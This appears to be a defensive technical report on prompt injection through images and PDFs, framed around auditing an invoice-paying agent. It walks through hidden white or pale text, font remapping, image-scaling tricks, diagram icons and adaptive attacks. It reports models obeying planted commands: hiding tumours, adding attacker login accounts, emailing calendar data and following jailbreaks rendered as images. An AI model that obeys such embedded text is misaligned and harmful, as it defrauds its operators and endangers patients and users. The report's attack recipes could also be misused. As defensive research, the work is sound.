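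Converting every page to an image and giving the model only that image keeps out text that never appears on the page. This is the strongest remedy for this kind of attack if the software applies it to every document. It does not keep out text that is in the image but too faint or small for the clerk to notice.

A filter that checks only the text extracted from a PDF can't detect how an attacker hid an instruction, because plain text doesn't record its colour or position on the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, including invoices and forms, and hid instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught 25% of the hidden instructions from the extracted text. A detector that also examined the structure of the PDF caught 971 of the 973 in the test set and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. The researchers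 made all the files with their own software and didn't test scans or adaptive attackers, so the detector's results may not carry over to real invoices.

Scanning software often puts an invisible OCR layer behind the page image to make the document searchable, so hidden text is not suspicious in itself. The auditor should compare that layer with the visible words instead of rejecting every file that has one.

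### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some researchers have hidden text in their PDFs to influence the reviews of people who hand papers to a chatbot. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) catalogues 18 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) that contain hidden instructions for an AI reviewer. Ten had instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The other three gave a detailed outline of strengths to praise. According to *Publish to Perish* (2025), one of the hidden instructions was in white type at the end of the paper.

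Instructions hidden in white text can sway models that review papers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested this on 1,000 conference submissions, in an experiment that a later paper, *ChatGPT* (2025), summarises. The researcher, Keuper, converted the submissions from PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format, and asked several models to review them with and without the hidden text. The conversion removed the text's colour, the one property that made the instruction suspicious. The hidden text raised ratings strongly, in some cases to perfect acceptance scores. Many of the models were already inclined to accept papers, which leaves less room for an attack to show its effect.

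In *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) put deliberate errors into versions of a urology manuscript and then added a hidden sentence of praise. After the sentence was added, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini went from never recommending acceptance to recommending it nearly every time when given a neutral request for a review. The hidden sentence also reduced the share of reviews that identified all the planted errors from 18.9% to 8.5%.

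Asking for a strict review didn't solve the problem. Two of the models still recommended acceptance every time, and the third recommended minor revisions for every manuscript. All three were small models that newer ones have replaced, and the test used a single paper, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. Still, the failure of the stricter request suggests that adding "be careful" to an invoice agent's standing instructions may not protect it.

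Some attacks hide instructions without using white text. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes one that alters a font so that the page shows an ordinary line, such as a copyright notice, while the extractor returns an instruction. Searching the page for white text would not find it. Changing only a paper's figures also shifted the scores that AI reviewers gave in a benchmark that *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes.

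*IntraGuard* (2026) reports that ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used instructions hidden in PDFs to identify reviewers who had broken its review policy, and rejected the submissions of 398 of them. Evidently, hidden text in a PDF still reached widely used chatbots in 2026.

### Faint and small type in medical images

A model can read text in an image even if the file has no text layer, so an attacker only has to make the text hard for a person to notice while keeping it readable for the model. Printing and scanning a page removes white text on a white background, because it leaves no ink. Pale grey text does print, and a greyscale or colour scan usually preserves it, but a pure black-and-white scan may erase it.

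Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether such text could make a model overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. Across 594 attacks, the planted instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. A doctor judged each answer, which didn't count as harmful if the model openly mentioned that it was ignoring a tumour as instructed.

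| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Clusmann and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the increase in missed tumours, which ranged from about a third for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. Subtracting the normal misses is sensible, because any attack would otherwise look effective against a model that misses 41% of tumours without one. But the rates are averages over three routes, so they don't isolate the effect of instructions in images. The instruction was typed into the request, placed in the tumour image, or placed in an image sent just before it. The last route did less harm than the other two.

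Making the text faint affected the models differently. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many tumours with dark grey text on black, or with tiny text, as with large, clear text. Low contrast cut the miss rate from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An auditor can't tell by looking which text a model will read, and a result for one model may not hold for another.

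The researchers also tried two remedies. Reminding the model of its ethical duties cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't protect the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first answer didn't protect them either.

In a follow-up, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 surgical video clips. They overlaid false findings as text, such as a statement that there was no bleeding. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy across all tasks fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

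In a smaller test on ten clips that showed bleeding, the researchers made the false text look like information from the surgical equipment. o4-mini-high had 50% accuracy with both this disguised overlay and the open one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% with the disguised overlay and 77% with the open one. Like a forged account number, the overlays contained false data but no commands, so a text search for commands would have missed them.

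### Image files that coding assistants read

Two reports from mid-2026 show what can happen when a program checks only text but an agent also reads images. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes InkJect, an attack in which the AI security company DeepKeep put instructions into an image in a public code repository. When a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website, the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use. The page worked, so the developer had no reason to look further.

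DeepKeep tried near-white text on white, and tilted or distorted text. OCR scanners could not read the distorted text, but the models could. According to *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on DeepKeep's own post, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all obeyed both versions, though they would have refused the same commands as plain text. Davison says success rates varied among the models but gives no figures. OCR can therefore miss text that these models obey, but it is unclear how often this happens.

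The second attack, Ghostcommit, came from the academic ASSET Research Group. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the researchers put the instructions in an image and referred to the image in a text file that guides coding agents on a project. An agent followed the instructions later, while working on something else. *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, an article from the outlet Cyber Security News, reports that the attack aimed to leak a file holding a project's secrets, and that two AI code reviewers had immediately flagged the same request when it was in plain text.

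NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* quotes the researchers as writing, "Nobody looks at images." The text file was harmless on its own, and the image did nothing until an agent opened it. An auditor who checks each file separately could approve both. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be an email that refers to an attached picture for the payment details, so the auditor should test messages together with their attachments.

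### Images that change when software shrinks them

Software often shrinks a large image before sending it to a model. It calculates each pixel of the smaller image from several pixels of the original, giving some more weight than others. An attacker who knows the method can alter the heavily weighted pixels so that the original looks harmless but the smaller copy contains legible words. A person who carefully examines the file at full size will miss the instruction.

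In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack in August 2025 on Google's command-line program Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and developer interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI agent Genspark. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the model emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. This also depended on a setting that let the model use a connected automation service without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so the user couldn't have seen what the model received.

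The post contains no success rates, and an attacker has to work out how each product shrinks images. Trail of Bits advises against looking for the safest shrinking method, because other methods may also have weaknesses. It first recommends not shrinking images at all and limiting the size of uploads instead. If the software has to shrink them, it should show the user a preview of the image the model will receive. The company considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

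A preview protects users only if they look at it, and nobody watches the invoice agent work. The operator can instead save the reduced image, run OCR on both it and the original, and hold any invoice whose reduced copy contains words that OCR didn't find in the original. OCR may miss faint or distorted text, so a person should also inspect a sample of the reduced images.

### Labels and arrows in diagrams

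A flowchart sets out short instructions in order, which is also a natural way to write a plan for an agent. A supplier might attach a diagram of its billing process with a box telling customers to update the bank details they have on file. If a clerk asks the agent to describe the diagram, the agent should report that step without carrying it out.

Text extraction makes diagrams harder to check. An extractor may return the labels without the arrows that connect them, leaving a filter with separate phrases that look harmless individually. A vision-language model receives the whole image and can read the boxes in sequence.

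A diagram may instruct an agent without using any words. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used rows of icons and picture puzzles to make agents carry out simple commands, including deleting a file. OCR filters were ineffective because the pictures contained no text. The team chose the symbols for the attack, so the demonstrations don't show how often an agent would act on labels in a normal flowchart. An auditor can test this by adding a harmless step to a copy of a typical diagram, asking the agent only to describe it, and checking whether the agent performs the step.

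### Pages that are hard to read

On difficult pages, the extracted text differs more from what the model sees. An OCR pipeline has to find text before it can read it, and it can miss some in a crowded layout. A line in a margin or between table cells may then be missing from the transcript even though it is still in the page image.

Columns cause a different error, in which the extractor may find every word but join them in the wrong order. An instruction that runs across two columns can reach a text filter in pieces, and two harmless lines can combine into what looks like an instruction. Complicated reading order also occurs in legitimate documents. Liu and Ming's scanner for risky PDF structures flagged possible order problems in 3.08% of 4,722 academic papers. Such a warning is reason enough to compare the page with its extracted text, but not to block the file.

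Handwriting varies more than print, and a stamp can cover parts of letters, so OCR is likely to return fragments of handwritten or stamped text. A vision-language model can use context to guess what is missing, which works better for a sentence than for an account number. On a damaged page, the model may therefore interpret a planted command correctly but misread the account number it has to pay. Stamps and handwritten notes are also useful to an attacker because a word such as "approved" may look as if the company's own staff added it. The surgical test suggests that some models are misled by text that resembles an official part of the picture.

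If the resolution is low enough, the model will miss words too, much as DeepSeek-OCR did in experiments with heavy compression. Some agents can zoom, so the auditor should test the smallest type at every magnification the agent can request.

### One invoice page, compared three ways

Suppose the wholesaler receives a one-page PDF from a Polish supplier. The page is a colour scan with a text layer behind it, and the wholesaler's software sends the model both the extracted text and a reduced image of the page. An attacker has tampered with the file in several ways, more than a real attacker would need.

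| Part of the page | What the clerk sees | What the extractor returns | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo on a dark background | The logo | The company name | The logo, with extra words that appear when the image shrinks |
| Total | 4,180 euros | 4,180 euros | The same amount twice |
| Blank left margin | Nothing | A sentence about skipping a bank check | The sentence, as text |
| Account number | Ends in 4417 | Ends in 9026 | Both numbers |
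| Stamp over the payment terms | The stamp and half a line | Broken letters | The stamp and perhaps the whole line |
| Pale print at the foot | A faint grey strip | Nothing | A readable sentence, if the agent zooms in |

Comparing the page with the extracted text reveals the sentence in the margin and the second account number, but not the words in the logo, which appear only in the reduced image. The pale print is the hardest to catch because both the clerk and the extractor miss it. The auditor has to enlarge the page and raise its contrast, or ask the model to transcribe everything it can read and compare the result with the page and the extracted text.

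The mismatch between the visible account number and the one in the text layer is a reason to stop the payment. Telling the model to prefer the visible number would produce the right number for this file, but the attacker could just as easily have changed the visible page instead. A digital signature wouldn't resolve the conflict either, because it covers the whole file, including any false text.

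The clerk's daily check can catch the fraud only if the clerk compares the payment with the page itself. If the payment system displays the invoice data that the extractor supplied, the payment and the record will both end in 9026 and look correct.

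## Testing whether a model reads an instruction in an image and whether it obeys it

The pale sentence at the foot of the Polish invoice does harm only if the model reads it and acts on it. If the wholesaler tests the agent on such a page and the payment goes through correctly, the model may have missed the sentence, or it may have read it and still followed the clerk's request. If it missed the sentence, larger type or a newer model could remove the protection. If it read the sentence and ignored it, the protection comes from training, and an attacker would look for wording that gets past it.

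Early models often failed to read text in images correctly. In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) put the questions from eight standard tests into the images and gave the models no other instruction. GPT-4V kept most of its accuracy on most of the tests, but the smaller LLaVA-1.5 fell from 58% to zero on one set of questions about pictures. When asked to transcribe the text in 30 images, GPT-4V was nearly perfect, while LLaVA recognised words but got the meaning wrong. By 2025, reading was less of an obstacle. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), every model recognised the text in a picture, but only the larger ones followed it.

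### The same document as text and as an image

A tester can find out what difference an image makes by giving a model the same document and the same planted command twice, once as text and once as a picture of the page. Liu and colleagues did this with 191 English questions and their source documents. They kept the user's question and the system prompt as text both times, and used the system prompt to tell the model to treat the document as untrusted.

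The planted command was to add a marker after the answer, to put the marker and the answer on one line in a set format, or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the command in its visible reply. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for text and then for images.

| Model | Append a marker | Change the format | Replace the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
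| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.8 → 5.0 | 71.7 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 78.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.0 → 0.0 | 72.1 → 0.0 | 29.5 → 1.1 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 5.1 → 0.0 | 0.9 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.0 → 47.3 | 97.9 → 59.8 | 30.6 → 0.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.1 → 4.5 | 61.6 → 1.9 | 0.2 → 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.9 → 0.6 | 89.3 → 6.7 | 3.6 → 0.0 |

In all 18 comparisons, models obeyed commands less often when they appeared in an image than in text. GPT-5-nano appended the marker in 78.0% of text cases and in no image cases. Haiku 5.5 also obeyed no commands in images, but it had obeyed so few in text that its rate could hardly fall.

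Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite have opposite weaknesses. Qwen seldom obeyed commands in images to append a marker, but it obeyed commands to replace its answer 78.0% of the time. Gemini almost never replaced its answer but obeyed about half of the other commands. An auditor who tested only one kind of command could pass either model by mistake. These commands change only the wording of a reply, so the rates don't measure how often an agent would obey a command to click or pay.

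A command in an image could also fail because the model reads the whole page badly. Liu and colleagues checked this by scoring answers to questions about documents with no command in them. On the original questions, image scores were 93% to 102% of text scores. On harder questions that required two pieces of evidence, Qwen's image score was only 62% of its text score. But on the 46 documents whose questions Qwen answered perfectly in both forms, it appended the marker in 72.4% of text cases and 3.4% of image cases, so poor reading of the document can't explain the gap.

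### Transcribing, understanding and obeying

Liu and colleagues then gave three of the models separate tests of reading and obeying. For transcription, the model had to copy the planted passage word for word without carrying it out. For understanding, it had to pick the requested operation from four options and name the exact marker or phrase. For execution, the model answered the original question, and the researchers checked whether it obeyed the command. These are the rates for page images, in per cent:

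| Model and command | Transcribed | Understood | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, append | 67 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, format | 72 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, replace | 76 | 49 | 77 |
| GPT-5-nano, append | 52 | 64 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, format | 54 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, replace | 37 | 86 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, append | 91 | 91 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, format | 98 | 93 | 58 |
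| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replace | 96 | 99 | 0 |

Gemini identified 99% of the replacement commands and obeyed none, so illegibility does not explain its resistance. High scores for transcription or understanding are strong evidence that a model read a command.

Low scores are weaker evidence that it didn't. When Qwen received the replacement command as text and had to copy it, it succeeded once in 90 cases. In the other 89 it obeyed the command instead of copying it, so it had clearly read it. Qwen also appended the marker in 73% of text cases while identifying that command correctly in only 9%. An auditor can read the combined results of the transcription and execution tests this way:

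| Transcribed? | Obeyed? | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model read the command and kept to the user's request | Try other wordings and several attempts |
| Yes | Yes | The model read and obeyed the command | Treat this route as open |
| No | No | The text may have been illegible | Try larger type and every zoom level |
| No | Yes | The command interfered with the transcription test | Treat this route as open |

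The user's request can also determine whether a model obeys a command. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues left the page unchanged and had the user either forbid or allow the operation commanded on the page, without naming it. With permission, Gemini obeyed every command in both text and images, although it had rarely obeyed image commands when the user forbade it. Qwen also obeyed many more image commands with permission, while GPT-5-nano still obeyed them far less often than text commands. A clerk who tells the invoice agent to "do what each invoice asks" gives much the same permission, so the wholesaler should test the agent with requests that clerks really write.

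### Type size and legibility

Text in an image goes from unreadable to readable for a model over a narrow range of font sizes. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) rendered 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white in twelve font sizes and asked four models to follow the instructions in the image. This is a jailbreak test, because the user wants the forbidden content, but it also shows how small the type can get before the attack fails. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted any that gave information useful for the harmful purpose as a success, even if they included a warning.

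At a font size of 6 pixels, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4o to 24% for Qwen3-VL-4B. They rose steeply as the font size increased to about 8 to 10 pixels, then levelled off. Mistral-Large-3's rate rose from 15.0% at 6 pixels to 67.9% at 8 and 73.5% at 10, and barely rose at larger sizes.

Cisco, where the three researchers work, later sorted failures by cause. It chose 50 requests that had succeeded as text but failed as degraded images. At 6 pixels, GPT-4o couldn't read 35 of the 50 and refused only 10. When Cisco altered the images to make the text easier for models to read, the number GPT-4o couldn't read fell to 10, but the number it refused rose to 28, and only one more request succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same treatment of heavily blurred images raised the success rate from zero to 28%. Models that fail on illegible text can therefore differ in how reliably they refuse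 the same requests when they can read them.

Distortion affects models differently. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rates for Mistral-Large-3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made no difference to GPT-4o. Moderate blur barely affected Mistral, while heavy blur cut Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7%. The sizes also refer to the image the model receives, so software that shrinks a scan can push a line below the threshold, and an agent that zooms in can bring it back above. The wholesaler should find the threshold for its own model by running test pages through the live system, using harmless sentences in a range of sizes.

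Making pages less legible on purpose is a poor defence. When Liu and colleagues increased either the type size or the resolution from the lowest to the highest of three settings, the rate at which Qwen obeyed the replacement command rose by more than 25 percentage points. But the coarsest pages reduced its score on harmless questions from 48.7 to 42.2. An agent that reads invoices would probably start misreading digits while it could still read the attacker's sentences.

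### Repeated commands and several attempts

A model may ignore a legible command in one form and obey it in another. Including the formatting command twice raised Qwen's obedience to it in images by 24.4 points, although repetition hardly affected obedience to the appending command. Presentation mattered more. In the main results, where the command was inside the document's text, Qwen appended the exact phrase in 5.0% of image cases. That rose to 51.1% when Liu and colleagues put the command on its own page with slightly different wording. For the invoice agent, a cover sheet may therefore be more dangerous than a sentence among the payment terms.

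To test the effect of repeated attempts, the researchers wrote 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 documents and tried the best ones on 60 others. They counted an attack on a document as successful once any attempt had produced exactly the requested result. On the first attempt, Qwen's success rate for appending was 37.4 percentage points lower with images than with text. After eight attempts, which an attacker could make by sending eight invoices, the difference was 3.3 points, and the formatting command had succeeded on every document with both images and text. Gemini's resistance to those two commands also weakened with more attempts, but it continued to resist replacement. GPT-5-nano was harder to attack through images than through text throughout.

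Larger models are better at resisting plain commands in images, but an adaptive attacker can still succeed against them. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 100 document images while the user asked an ordinary question about each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model called the exact tool the attacker wanted, with the exact details. Commands written plainly in the image succeeded in 0%, 9% and 18% of cases respectively. An adaptive attacker with up to 1,600 tries per case succeeded in 47%, 47% and 85%.

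In those tests the attacker tuned the text using the user's actual question. When Chen and colleagues moved the finished text to another document with another question, it still worked in 30% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 56% for Gemini. An attacker who doesn't know the clerk's exact request could therefore tune the text on an invented one. If the wholesaler tests only plain commands, it will learn little about how the model responds to a determined attacker.

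### OCR transcripts and page images

In the OCR experiment described at the start of the report, Qwen obeyed 41.8% of commands in an OCR transcript and 1.1% in the page image, even though the transcript contained only what the OCR program could read from that image, mistakes included.

Liu and colleagues also corrected the OCR mistakes inside the planted commands. This raised the share of replies with exactly the right marker by 14.4 points but raised obedience by only 3.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The OCR mistakes mainly caused the model to copy the marker incorrectly and did little to stop it from obeying.

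A company that sends the model both the transcript and the image probably loses most of the protection of sending only the image. The wholesaler still needs OCR for account numbers, but ordinary code can extract the number and the amount from the transcript without showing the model the rest. The 1.1% figure doesn't guarantee that sending only the image is safe either, because it applies to one small model and to commands within the body of a document.

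### How a command spreads across a page image

Blocking the positions that held a command stopped Qwen from obeying commands in text but hardly affected commands in images. Liu and colleagues tested this on 48 documents with two kinds of command, and ran controls that blocked other positions or the whole page. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still produced exactly what the command asked for.

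| What the researchers blocked | Text, append | Text, format | Image, append | Image, format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 83 | 53 | 79 |
| The same number of other positions | 94 | 86 | 49 | 80 |
| The command's positions | 0 | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| The whole page with the command | – | – | 0 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues then tested where else the visual tokens carried the command. They kept the command's own positions blocked and replaced the visual tokens for the rest of the page with tokens from a clean copy, and the model stopped obeying. When they instead used tokens from a copy whose command named a different code, the model's replies matched those it gave for that other page. The pages were identical outside the area of the command, so the tokens there could differ only because the encoder had spread information about the command into them.

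### Rendering untrusted text as an image

If models obey text more readily than images, a defender can turn untrusted text into images. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defence called Pictionary that does this. When one of the agent's tools returns an email, web page or file as text, Pictionary draws the words in black on white and gives the model only the image. The user's request and the system prompt stay as text. Pictionary filters nothing, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack.

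The researchers first tested whether six models favor instructions given as text or as images when there is no attack. They gave each model two harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. The models nearly always followed an instruction that came alone, whether it was text or an image. When one instruction came as text and a conflicting one as an image, Claude Haiku 4.5 was twice as likely to follow the text as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 was 300 times as likely.

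Zhang and colleagues then tested Pictionary on ten models with seven fixed attack templates. In their first benchmark, DirectInject, the user supplies a document with a planted command, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker named, whatever details it fills in. In AgentDojo, the command arrives through one of the agent's tools, and an attack succeeds only if it achieves its exact goal. Rendering made no model more vulnerable. It cut the attack success rate for GPT-5.4 mini from 75.0% to zero on DirectInject and from 29.2% to 7.7% on AgentDojo. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks still succeeded in 55.4% of cases on DirectInject and 41.5% on AgentDojo.

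Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so the team also used adaptive attackers. One program learned by trial and error to add short endings to the attack text. Another used a language model to rewrite whole attacks after seeing the results. Seven human experts spent 144 hours writing attacks, which cost about $20,000. The researchers pooled all the attacks and replayed them on up to 45 AgentDojo banking cases, counting a case as lost if any attack in the pool worked.

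| Model | Untrusted content as text | Rendered as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited most, but attacks succeeded against it without the defence partly because the researchers had told it to act without asking for clarification. With its default prompt, no attack had succeeded in their trials, often because the model put off payments that seemed unclear. The defence stopped the attack in one case for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It did so in only about one case each for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, too few to show that rendering helps models that already resist most attacks.

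The effect of rendering on legitimate work depended on how exactly the agent had to copy text. In simulated customer-service conversations, rendering lowered task success by 0.9 to 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real software, Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. An agent must quote a line of code exactly to change it, and the share of Haiku's edits that failed because it misquoted the code rose from 0.8% to 37.4%.

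Account numbers must also be read exactly. On rendered AgentDojo pages, Haiku transcribed 99.4% of all words correctly, but only 92.7% of those that contained a digit or belonged to an email or web address. In several examples, models added or dropped a zero in a long account number, so the wholesaler couldn't rely on a rendered page for the account numbers it sends payments to. Rendering also raised the cost of each task by 26% to 55% in the two larger tests.

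The layout of a long document can also affect the results. When Zhang and colleagues rendered long tool outputs as one tall image, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite completed 20% of the tasks, compared with 83% when it had the text. Splitting the output into pages raised the completion rate to 70%.

Pictionary does not help with content that arrives as an image, as the researchers acknowledge. In a screenshot, scan or photograph, the attacker's command is already in an image, which is where the defence would have put it. Pictionary therefore does not protect a computer-use agent. The invoice agent could use it for the text of emails, but it would not help with scanned invoices. For PDFs, drawing the page itself would be safer than drawing the extracted text, which would turn a hidden white sentence into clear black type.

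Attackers can also strengthen a text attack by adding an image. In a simulated public chat channel, Chen and colleagues tested an assistant whose prompt contained strong warnings against planted commands. Adaptive text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5, but attacks combining text with an image succeeded in 90% of cases. Operators shouldn't treat images as a safe channel, even if models are less likely on average to follow instructions in images than in text.

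### Why models obey images less

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning, in which developers train a model to follow instructions by showing it requests and good replies. The requests are mostly text, and the model is usually asked to describe images or answer questions about them. A model trained this way could learn to act on commands in text but treat sentences in images as content. Chen and colleagues independently suggest the same explanation.

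One test compared models before and after instruction tuning. Tuning raised the attack success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 2.4% to 69.0% for text but only from zero to 4.8% for images. But the larger InternVL3.5-38B already had rates of 50.0% for text and 2.4% for images before tuning, so much of its gap between text and images existed by then.

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to answer 12,379 harmless requests rendered as images. The training data contained no attacks, yet on DirectInject the success rate of attacks through images rose by 13 to 19 points. This supports their explanation, but the experiment had no control group of models trained on the same requests in text form, so the extra training may have made the models more likely to follow instructions in general.

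Li and colleagues (2023) provide some independent support. They trained a model on 846,000 examples in which the request appeared inside the picture. The new model scored 52% on the picture questions where LLaVA-1.5 had scored zero. A model can evidently learn to follow instructions in images from ordinary training data.

Presenting text as an image may weaken a model's reasoning as well as its obedience. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems as text and as images and examined more than 5,000 errors. On school mathematics problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters per answer when it received text and 32 when it received an image, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 31%. A handwriting font also lowered accuracy, even though the two models they checked for transcription errors misread few words. They conclude that the models read the images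 well enough but skipped the step-by-step reasoning.

The short answers may help explain why Qwen so often obeyed the command to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. Obeying that command takes less writing than answering the question and then adding a marker. Nobody has tested this explanation, but instruction tuning alone doesn't explain why one kind of command kept most of its effect in images while the others lost theirs.

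Sun and colleagues closed most of the gap in accuracy by training the models on their own written reasoning, paired with images of the same problems. Qwen's accuracy on the mathematics images rose to 93%. They didn't measure prompt injection, so training that improves a model's performance on images might also make it more likely to obey commands planted in them. An operator who relies on the gap should repeat the paired test after every model update.

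### Models trained to use screens

An agent that uses screens has to rely on words in images, such as those on buttons, dialog boxes and form labels, to decide what to do next. Zhang and colleagues expect training for this work to shrink the gap. If they are right, a computer-use model could be easier to attack through images than the general model it is based on.

The evidence so far doesn't show such a rise. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and XLANG Lab, 2026) trained a model to work from screenshots alone and tested it on RedTeamCUA, the benchmark of planted web text described earlier. Attacks on the model succeeded in 16.4% of cases, compared with 36.6% for the general model Qwen3.7, 15.6% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

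The lower overall rate combines results that differ widely between services. On the file-sharing service, the screen-trained model completed 94.8% of its legitimate tasks, and 27.1% of the attacks succeeded. On the chat service, only 7.6% of the attacks succeeded, but the model completed just 32.6% of its legitimate tasks, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out. The two Qwen models also differ in more than screen training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training.

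*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that none of 140 handwritten, multi-step browser attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. With that many trials, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 2.6%. The system prompt didn't account for the resistance, so Saban attributes it to the models' training. But up to 100% of handwritten attacks worked on the same models in a benchmark for coding agents. Developers can apparently train a model to resist planted commands in the browser without making it safe elsewhere.

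It is still unclear how screen training alone affects a model's resistance to embedded instructions. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark for agents on mobile phones, leaves out models built specifically for screens and lists their vulnerability as an open question. A useful experiment would train copies of one model with and without screen tasks, then give both the paired test. Until someone does that, a deployer can't infer a screen agent's resistance from results for general models.

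### Jailbreaks written in images

Research on jailbreaks has often found that models are easier to attack through images than through text. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite FigStep, an attack that presented harmful requests as images and succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models. The usual explanation is that developers train models mostly on text examples to refuse harmful requests. But the same models are harder to attack when a planted command comes in an image instead of text.

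Zhang and colleagues resolve this by separating refusal from obedience, both of which they believe are weaker for images. In a jailbreak, the user asks the model to follow the picture, so only a refusal can stop the attack, and weaker refusal helps the attacker. In an injection, the command in the picture competes with the user's own request, so weaker obedience works against the attacker. The command is often for something ordinary, such as a payment, which the model has little reason to refuse.

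The newer results of Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that images no longer make jailbreaks easier in every case. They compared each request as text with the same request in an image at the most effective font size:

| Model | Text | Image, best size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

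None of the four models was easier to attack through images than through text, although the difference for Qwen3-VL-4B is negligible. The choice of requests probably widened the gap for the other three, because many came from methods developed for text. Requests with computer-generated strings of odd characters succeeded against GPT-4o in 76.4% of cases as text and 4.9% as images. Requests that a language model had rewritten in ordinary prose lost less of their effect, with the success rate falling from 71.2% to 38.4%. Attacks designed for images could exceed both image success rates.

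## Testing in more than one language and script

The wholesaler's invoices arrive in German, Polish, Arabic and Japanese, but most experiments that distinguish whether a model can read embedded instructions from whether it follows them used English text. A result from an English page may not hold for an Arabic one, because a model can be worse at reading Arabic, less likely to follow instructions written in it, or both.

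### Three languages in one attack

The clerk's request and the supplier's invoice can be in different languages, and the attacker can write the planted text in a third. A Japanese invoice can carry a sentence in English, Polish or any other language the model understands. If nobody at the company reads that language, a clerk who notices the sentence won't know what it says.

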